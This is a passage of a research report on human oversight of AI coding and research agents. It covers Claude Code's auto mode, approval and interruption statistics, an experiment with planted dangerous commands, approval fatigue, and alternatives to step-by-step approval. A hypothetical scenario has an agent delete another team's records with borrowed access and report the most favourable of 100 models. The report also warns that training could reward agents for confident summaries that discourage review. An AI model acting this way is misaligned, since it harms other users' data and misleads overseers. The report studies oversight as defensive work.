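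For users who had already turned approval off, the new default adds a check. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the permission checks. Auto mode also suspends any rule that allows a very broad class of commands, such as every Python script, so a model now checks commands that previously ran without review. The change in default reduces approval by people, but it could increase the share of actions that either a person or a model reviews.

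Anthropic justifies the change partly by citing the tester study mentioned earlier, in which people caught few of the planted commands. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

An organisation can also set the default for its staff. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and administrators elsewhere can turn the mode off. Many people's level of oversight may therefore depend on an administrator's decision they never hear about.

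OpenAI's Codex offers a similar choice of modes. In a security test commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026, testers ran Codex in both a mode called Auto-review and one called Full Access. However, the availability of these modes doesn't show how many people use each one.

### Users' settings

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions well before the default changed. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but adds that some users may have been changing a default they never wanted.

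Another possible explanation is that the most experienced users were different from the start. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who use an agent this heavily may have wanted to give it more independence from the beginning, while more cautious people may have used it less or stopped. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to track how the same users' settings changed over time.

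According to figures from June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions across all users started in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a permission request.

Such a rule can be harmless, as when it lets the agent list the files in a folder without asking. But some rules are so broad that they amount to auto-approve. An agent that may run any Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere from inside the script. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had broad rules of this kind. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case,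 almost half of active users had effectively removed approval for shell commands, and in the second, about a quarter had.

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. This is better evidence of a trend than the 25% figure for bypass mode, which comes from a single date in June. The February figures of 20% and 40% separate users by experience, while the June figure combines everyone, so comparing them doesn't show whether auto-approve had risen or fallen.

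Combining new and experienced users into one auto-approval rate can also hide a change. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group runs 100 sessions a week. The overall rate is 30%. A few months later, the new users have become experienced, so the original users auto-approve 40% of their 200 sessions, while newcomers auto-approve 20% of another 300. The overall rate has fallen to 28%, although nobody has become more cautious. Such rapid growth is plausible, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

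All of these figures predate the August change. They come from a period when step-by-step approval was the default, but new users now have to turn it on.

### Interventions during a session

Users who stop approving actions can still watch and interrupt. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's request and stopping. Anthropic sees the higher rate as part of the shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

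*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in the trade publication The Decoder, describes the same result less favourably, as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns pass without interrupting.

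A higher interruption rate is also weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing a request, but someone on auto-approve has to interrupt, and so would probably interrupt more even if both objected equally often. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And the study compares averages for groups of users, so the experienced users who interrupt may not be the ones who auto-approve, and some of those who auto-approve could be not monitoring at all.

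Users make many interruptions for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the code. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they provide context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

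Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This decline and the higher interruption rate among experienced users can both be true, because the employee figure tracks interventions per session over time, while the other compares interruptions per turn among customers with different amounts of experience.

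Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so interventions probably fell from 5.4 to 3.3 partly because people had less to correct. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and employees who had stopped checking would also intervene less. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how many mistakes remained at the end of the sessions.

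Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Another 12% were to request a password or other access it lacked, and 13% were to clarify a vague request.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over the months studied, but the longest turns grew longer. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined or because people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. These rare turns matter more than the median for concerns about long unattended runs, since a few very long runs can contain a large share of an agent's work.

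### The share of actions that involve a person

To look beyond Claude Code, Anthropic analysed nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. A model classified each call from its surrounding text. By this estimate, 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

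People were less involved in more complex work. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may account for a larger share of complex tasks. Both explanations could be true, but Anthropic couldn't separate their effects because it couldn't see how experienced its API customers' users were.

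These percentages are best treated as upper limits. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, the model was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving no human, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a human when none was involved. For example, a user's message might appear in the text only because the agent was moderating it. Human involvement also doesn't imply approval. A person who typed a request and left would not have approved anything, but their message might still make the call look supervised.

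The 73% also leaves out any review that a company's staff do after the agent acts, because Anthropic could see only the text around each call. It is an upper limit on involvement visible at the time of the action, and the share of work that someone eventually reviews could be higher.

Counting actions also gives long runs more weight than short ones. If nine agents each make ten tool calls with a person approving every one, and a tenth makes 900 calls overnight without approval, people supervise nine of the ten agents but only 90 of the 990 calls, or about 9%. A company that counts agents and a critic who counts calls could therefore reasonably disagree about whether human oversight is nearly complete or almost absent.

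The API figures cover a single period, so they can't show whether human involvement is falling. The total number of unsupervised actions has probably risen, though, because people use agents much more. In a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic notes that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025. If the share of actions with human involvement had stayed at 73% while the total number of actions doubled, the number without human involvement would also have doubled.

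### Published agent loops

Some users no longer write each instruction themselves. In June 2026, a slogan spread among programmers that people should design loops to prompt their agents instead of prompting them directly. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines 50 such loops from a public catalogue, the Loop Library. Each loop is a reusable set of instructions that specifies what starts the agent, what it should achieve, how to check the result and when to stop.

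Eighteen of the 50 loops (36%) included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, affected a live system, involved money or reached the outside world. Only one loop relied on a person as its main check that the work was done. The main check was an automated test or fixed rule in 70% of the loops and another model's judgment in 22%.

People were much more involved at the start, launching 78% of the loops by hand. Macedo takes this as a sign that the practice has made more progress on checking when work is finished than on running without a person. But launching a loop takes only a moment, and the loop can then run unattended all night.

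The 36% doesn't show a trend, because nobody has coded an earlier collection in the same way. It also describes what designers published, which may differ from what people run. Macedo coded the loops alone and notes that the catalogue is not a random sample. Designers in the collection who specify where a person should decide tend to choose a few dangerous actions rather than every step. Almost two-thirds of the loops lacked even that, though some of those may never do anything dangerous.

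### What businesses report

The best-known evidence of stricter oversight is a KPMG survey of technology-sector leaders, reported by Blake (2026) in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*. In a single quarter, the share whose organisations had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not make decisions alone rose from 22% to 67%. Over the same period, the share whose organisations used agents reached 100%. KPMG advises companies on AI and so has an interest in how they see the technology's risks.

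KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), from the previous quarter, questioned 100 leaders in the sector. If the next survey was the same size and drew on similar companies, chance could explain a difference of about 12 percentage points, far less than the 45-point jump. But it's hard to believe that nearly half of large technology companies wrote such a rule within three months. A different mix of respondents may explain some of the jump. The jump could also reflect a real concern, since 67% of the leaders in the earlier survey named skills in human oversight as one of their biggest challenges in deploying agents.

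The change across industries was much smaller. In an earlier 2026 KPMG survey, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of businesses had such prohibited uses. By the third quarter the share was 49%, according to KPMG. Quoting the rise from 22% to 67% as a finding about businesses in general greatly exaggerates the change.

A company can also prohibit some uses of agents while requiring human approval less often overall. A bank might forbid agents to decide on loans but let them do everything else without asking. It would count as a company with stricter rules, even if people approved a much smaller share of its agents' actions than before. Companies may write these rules because they are about to give agents more freedom elsewhere.

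Other answers in KPMG's surveys show a move towards checking results. In the third quarter of 2025, 42% of leaders chose to have a person check an agent's outputs without overseeing each action, up from 25% in the previous quarter, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025). The share was nearly 60% in early 2026. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports that it fell to 52% in the second quarter, but that this approach was still the most common way to reduce the risks of agents.

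KPMG calls this approach "human-in-the-loop", but the person "does not oversee each agentic action or decision". In this report's terms, that person is in the loop for the result but on or out of the loop for the run. Step-by-step approval could therefore be declining even as more companies say they keep humans in the loop. In the same 2025 survey, the share of leaders who said they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight rose from 45% to 61%. This suggests more caution, but a company could meet that requirement by checking only outputs.

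The news site VentureBeat asked organisations that use autonomous agents a question closer to approval of actions (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). In July 2026, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone or were preparing to allow this within a year. In August, the share was 56%. A fall of 19 points in a month is too fast to reflect engineering work alone, so some of it probably comes from changed plans or different respondents. Even in August, more than half of these organisations accepted, or expected to accept, some live changes that no person had reviewed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes of this kind.

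These surveys record what respondents say about their organisations. KPMG surveys senior leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, who may know the official policy well but know little about which settings their programmers use. The Claude Code data come from the settings themselves, so they are better evidence of everyday practice, though only for one company's product.

### How far this applies to research

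Some of the evidence from coding products also applies to research, because researchers often use coding agents. Miao and colleagues ran their analysts in Claude Code, and Fujimura's papers came from Codex. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight to improve evaluation scores, and people review the finished code in the morning. In the API data, some highly autonomous agents submitted machine learning models to data science competitions.

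However, Anthropic's figures on auto-approve, bypass mode and interruptions come from interactive sessions. They probably exclude runs that a script starts while nobody is at the keyboard, which is how many research experiments with agents work. The figures could therefore understate how much research happens without approval, even if they are accurate for programmers working interactively.

Anthropic gives a reason why users may be slower to give up step-by-step approval in fields other than software. A programmer can test an agent's code by running it, so mistakes are easier to find and trust is easier to build. Elsewhere, a person may need as much expertise to check the output as to produce it. This reasoning seems plausible for a chemist deciding whether to let an agent control laboratory equipment. It is less convincing for data analysis, where a researcher who can't easily check an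 agent's work also can't easily judge its individual steps, and may decide that approving them is a waste of time.

Many research systems, such as Karpathy's autoresearch and the original Kosmos, never had step-by-step approval. Kosmos has since moved towards more human involvement, while Claude Code has moved towards less. Both could end up with a similar arrangement, in which people contribute to the plan and review the result, and the agent does most of the work in between without asking for approval.

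The approval still required in coding and business also misses decisions that matter in research. Claude Code's auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The approval steps in Macedo's collection cover similar dangers, and KPMG's respondents prohibit autonomous decisions in high-risk uses. An analytical choice such as how to measure immigration would trigger none of these safeguards, because it destroys nothing and the researcher can reverse it before publication. A research team that wants a person to approve such choices will usually have to tell the agent so, for example by instructing it to stop before it selects its main finding.

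## Do people catch mistakes when they approve each step?

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can miss most of the dangerous ones. In an experiment by Anthropic, testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands. In another experiment, with fewer requests in plainer language, participants stopped more than half of the actions they had not asked for. How well step-by-step approval works therefore seems to depend heavily on what people are shown, how often, and whether they can understand it. Neither experiment used research tasks, where mistakes are usually harder to spot than a dangerous command.

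### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

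Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. Using both together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, well below their overall refusal rate, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

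Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This drop fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

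One possible reason is that the testers were working in an environment built for the study, without their own code or data, so approving a destructive command was not obviously a mistake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A researcher whose only copy of a dataset was on the machine would probably read each request more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

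The sample was large enough to estimate the average to within about two percentage points, but only for this kind of command in this setting. Because each tester saw only one planted command, we also can't tell how caution varied between testers. One tester in seven may have read everything, or all of them may have read about one request in seven. An employer could address the first problem by choosing better approvers and the second by sending people fewer requests.

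The 89% for auto mode also needs caution. Anthropic designed auto mode to block exactly this kind of clearly dangerous command. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode each refused in this experiment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He would like more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

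### An experiment in which people did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and most of these participants allowed. They blocked the other six 68% of the time.

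These participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 requests, each stating in plain language the amount, recipient or data involved. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. They also needed no expertise to decide whether they wanted someone to read their messages. A person approving shell commands, however, often can't tell what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file, so even a fully alert person couldn't judge it without opening the file.

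Asking people less often did not by itself make them more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment began by writing standing rules for four kinds of action, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every step. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later and their rules affected which requests they saw. But it is evidence against the idea that fatigue is the whole problem.

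### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

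This evidence is more realistic than the experiment, but selection could explain much of the gap. The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose that 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode were seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged a total of 1,000 sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because blocked attempts also looked suspicious, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

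Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who switched to it may have had different tasks, more experience or better backups. They may also have used it for longer and riskier work, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Some actions in manually approved sessions may have run under a broad rule the user had written earlier, so nobody approved them at the time. A user who knowingly approved a risky action might still be counted as not having explicitly asked for it.

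Anthropic could address most of these problems by randomly assigning each new user a default mode and counting harmful sessions among all sessions. Until then, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that manual approval is safer, but it is weak evidence that auto mode is more than twice as safe.

### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, although it concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch bad requests. If 20 of every 1,000 requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, but so would someone who refused 20 at random and probably stopped none of the bad ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires testing them on requests known to be bad, so the planted commands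 are better evidence than the 97%.

People report a mixture of care and skimming. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it only works if people notice that a request is dangerous before they decide how closely to read it, and most of Anthropic's testers either did not notice or did not care.

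People who carefully review an agent's code don't seem much more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Many people may see the code as the product they are responsible for and the approvals as an interruption.

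Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Warning people about incidents therefore looks like a poor remedy, although a survey can't show that knowing about them had no effect. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed files approved several sensitive types of action more carefully, perhaps because the comparisons gave them something concrete to check.

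If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a person who sees five risky requests with one who must also approve hundreds of harmless ones and has stopped reading by the time the malicious request arrives. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Someone who has already seen 50 requests catches about 5% of dangerous commands. If a filter instead passed on only suspicious requests, including 89% of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer caught 17% of those, the two together would catch about 15%. But if the filter blocked the suspicious requests itself, it would stop all 89%, which is the argument for leaving the person out.

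### Plans and single steps

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The same people who seem to click through commands evidently do engage with plans, partly because a plan concerns things they know about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A plan shows the first three problems much more clearly than a list of commands does. Plans also come less often and at a point where changing direction takes little effort.

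Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers often drafted plans with the agent, going back and forth over the structure and sometimes writing part of the code themselves, because a design was easier to correct than finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

The interviews also suggest that people often reject a plan as an ordinary part of drafting it, whereas they usually reject a command because something is wrong. The 39% rejection rate for plans therefore shows that people have opinions about plans, but not that they find the mistakes in them. Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) mentions that users of another coding system, HULA, approved 82% of its plans.

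The results were less encouraging in an experiment with known mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an assistant on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the assistant's plans were flawed, and at least 73% of participants in every group trusted each one. The plans got slightly worse on average when people could edit them, because people damaged good plans more often than they repaired bad ones. The assistant used an old model, GPT-3.5, and the participants were crowd workers whose only stake was a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, so developers planning their own projects may well do better.

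In the same experiment, checking each step had one of its clearer successes on a task to plan a trip to Japan. The assistant's plan was fine, but when carrying it out, the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it worked alone and in 22% to 23% when people checked each action. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent did, which would lead them to miss this kind of mistake.

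### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also start from approval fatigue, but they blame how companies design agents. A user has to pursue their own goal, judge each request and keep track of a long plan, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes good oversight nearly impossible in the moment, and that long use of agents then weakens the skills oversight requires.

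Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies can use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that discourage a closer look. They don't show that this has happened.

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) studied industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for emergencies. The operator's skills decayed because the computer did the routine work, yet emergencies demanded more skill than usual. Operators who had once run the plant by hand could rely on that experience, but their successors would never have it. Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the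 job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. She called this check "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster and on more information than a person can follow.

Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. This applies directly to someone watching an agent's log overnight, but less directly to someone who approves steps, because the requests keep them busy. Approving steps is more like keeping a written log. Bainbridge remarked that making operators keep one doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

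Later research identified automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, a related effect called anchoring. An approval request makes both more likely because it presents one action that the agent has already chosen.

Mitchell and colleagues cite two newer studies. An observational study found signs of lost skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and the other study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also rely on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers said they knew agent-written code only superficially, and on users' reports of boredom.

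This evidence supports the general worry better than the specific claim. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is very different from the ability to spot a bad command. The interviews took place at one time, so they can't show that anyone's skills had declined. The two papers also share an author, Passi. None of these studies followed people for months as they approved agents' actions to see whether they got worse at catching mistakes.

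Reviewers may get worse at catching mistakes in three ways, each of which would need a different remedy. Fatigue within a session might disappear after a break. A habit of clicking "approve" could persist after the break but change if the requests became rarer or more informative. A researcher who has forgotten how to do the analysis, or never learned, would need practice. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence about fatigue, and the survey, in which a third of respondents had become less careful, suggests a habit. The evidence for lost skill comes mainly from settings other than agent oversight.

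#### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- **Deliberate friction:** users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Better-chosen decisions:** the agent asks only when it needs human judgment, and presents related actions together.
- **Monitoring of the reviewer:** the organisation checks whether review times are falling, or plants known errors, called canaries, to see whether the reviewer catches them.
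- **Training:** people regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Workload limits:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long runs in shifts.
- **Role design:** the reviewer has the right expertise and does not benefit from approving the output.

Writing down one's own view first seems especially suitable for research, because a researcher could choose a measure and a statistical model before seeing the agent's choice. Practice without AI follows Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Canaries are harder to reconcile with Bainbridge, who warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. They could still help measure how well people review, provided they stay rare and reviewers know the organisation uses them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers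 is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

It is unclear how well these remedies would work for agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned display for checking a web-browsing agent's answers, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new display helped the 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. In the earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The numbers are small, but a company looking at its own data could easily mistake faster, more confident checking for better checking.

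### Replacing the approver or redesigning the work

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people do a poor job of approving a long stream of actions. Anthropic concludes that a model should do most of the approving, while Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers and employers should change the work until people can do it well. Anthropic has the better evidence on dangerous commands, where its model caught more than six times as many as the testers did. But the testers worked under the arrangement that Mitchell and colleagues criticise, so the result can't show how well people would do under a better one.

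The two proposals are partly compatible, because a model could screen commands while people review plans and results. The remaining disagreement is about how this arrangement would affect those people later. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder, because the operator no longer knows what is going on. A researcher who approves nothing during a run may understand too little of it to judge the agent's report.

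For research, it matters more who would catch a bad analysis, which auto mode isn't designed to block. An experiment could test this by giving researchers an agent and simulated data from their own field, so that the experimenters know the right answer. In some runs, the agent would make a planted mistake, such as overwriting the raw data, duplicating rows when joining two tables, or switching to another outcome measure after a disappointing result. Most runs would contain none, since people search harder when they expect to find something. The researchers would be paid for correct conclusions, so that missing a mistake could lose them money.

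The experimenters would randomly assign each researcher to one of five arrangements: no review, approval of every step, an automated reviewer, a redesigned process, or the redesigned process plus the automated reviewer. In the redesigned process, researchers would write down their own analysis plan first, then examine tables and plots at a few fixed points. They would get the same total time as researchers approving every step, so that any advantage came from how they used it. The main outcome would be the share of final reports with a wrong conclusion, and the experimenters would also count the good steps each arrangement blocked. Each group would need about 150 runs with a planted mistake to detect a difference between catching 60% and 75% of the mistakes.

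If the automated reviewer alone did as well as the combination, there would be little reason to keep a person in the loop during a run. If the redesigned process caught joining errors and switched measures that the model missed, the case for redesign would be strong, even if the model was better at protecting the files. People and the model seem likely to catch different problems in this way, because people in the X-ray and physics projects described earlier found problems by looking at plots and results. Testing whether oversight makes people less capable over time would take longer. The experimenters would need to run the groups for perhaps a year, add a group that does its analyses by hand, and regularly test everyone without an agent.

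## What can replace approval of every step

Several arrangements could replace step-by-step approval, and each catches different mistakes. Limiting what an agent can access protects other people's data well, but it doesn't make the agent's findings correct. For that, someone needs to decide on the method before the run, or check the code and all the results afterwards.

Suppose an economist asks an agent to find out by morning whether a training programme raised workers' earnings. The agent's instructions still contain a persona from an old project, an economist who is sure such programmes work and who trusts their own judgment about which results are credible. The agent uses its user's login to a database shared with three other teams, so it can change their tables as well as read them. Overnight, it deletes records that look like duplicates but that another team needs. It also joins two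 tables incorrectly, so some workers are counted twice. After fitting 100 models, it reports one of the most favourable. The table gives a rough judgment of how each arrangement would deal with these problems.

| Arrangement | Deleted records | Workers counted twice | Favourable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions, isolated copy | Prevents the harm | No help | No help |
| Approval of the plan | Only if the plan mentions the deletion | Unlikely to help | Helps if the plan fixes how to choose the main result |
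| Approval of irreversible steps | Helps if the approver knows what the records are for | No help | No help before publication |
| Stage gates | Help only if one comes before the deletion | Help if someone checks the joined data | Help if someone fixes the method before seeing results |
| An agent that stops to ask | Helps only if the agent has doubts | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
| Automated reviewer of actions | Usually blocks it | No help | No help |
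| Inspection afterwards | Too late without a backup | Likely to help if the reader has the code | Likely to help if the reader has all 100 results |

### Limited permissions and isolated environments

The simplest way to protect the shared database is to give the agent a read-only login or a separate copy to work on. The agent could still attempt the deletion, but the shared database would be unaffected, regardless of the agent's persona or the time of night. If the records include personal details, the economist should also cut off the agent's network access, because an agent that can only read data can still send it elsewhere.

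Limiting access can also protect the way a system measures success. In *AutoResearchClaw*, experiment results pass through a program that the agent's code cannot change. But even if its access were perfectly limited, an agent could still count workers twice and choose a favourable model.

### Approval only before irreversible steps

If the agent needs to change the shared database, the economist could require approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a similar scheme in which the agent can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and deleting data, spending money or contacting outsiders needs stricter approval. A person can give standing approval for a routine action, but only for a specific command or resource, and the organisation should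 be able to audit and revoke that approval.

The deletion would then wait for a person, who is probably asleep. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or the system takes a safe option, usually blocking the action. Blocking seems right here, since at worst it wastes a night. Whoever answers needs to know what the records are for. The economist might well approve a request to delete 4,000 duplicate rows because it sounds like routine cleanup, so the request should go to the team that owns the table.

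Neither analytical mistake would trigger a request for approval, just as neither would under the approval steps in coding products. Publishing a finding is the step that is hard to undo.

### Approval of the plan

People engage with plans more than with single commands, but often not closely. In interviews for *Waypoint*, six of ten software practitioners described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. A reviewer also can't easily spot an assumption that the plan never states. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow, a restriction documented only in another team's notes.

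*Waypoint* introduces a system that makes the agent list its assumptions, state the evidence for each, and attach checks to each phase of the work. Sixteen participants used it to plan one software feature and used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another. Agents then carried out the accepted plans alone. They followed 31 of the 33 requests that participants had added to plans made with the system, compared with 11 of 18 for the ordinary plans. The requests differed between the two kinds of plan, so these rates aren't directly comparable. However, most of the requests that agents ignored under ordinary plans concerned tests and final checks, which people would want most in an unattended run.

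Reviewing and revising a structured plan took 18 minutes on average, compared with 8 for an ordinary one. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the structured plan alone, but they did no better on a short comprehension quiz. A clearer plan may therefore increase people's confidence more than their understanding.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee good execution. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, which used an old model, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in the wrong result. The economist's agent could have an excellent plan and still join the tables badly.

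Plan approval could do more to limit the persona's influence. The economist could require the plan to name the measure of earnings and the rule for choosing the main model, which would leave the agent less room to choose the ones it favours. Such instructions need to be specific. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents built tests meant to be difficult for other models. Detailed feedback on the agents' proposals lowered the other models' scores by 28 to 46.5 points, while general feedback lowered them by at most 13.8 points and in one case barely changed them.

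### An agent that stops to ask

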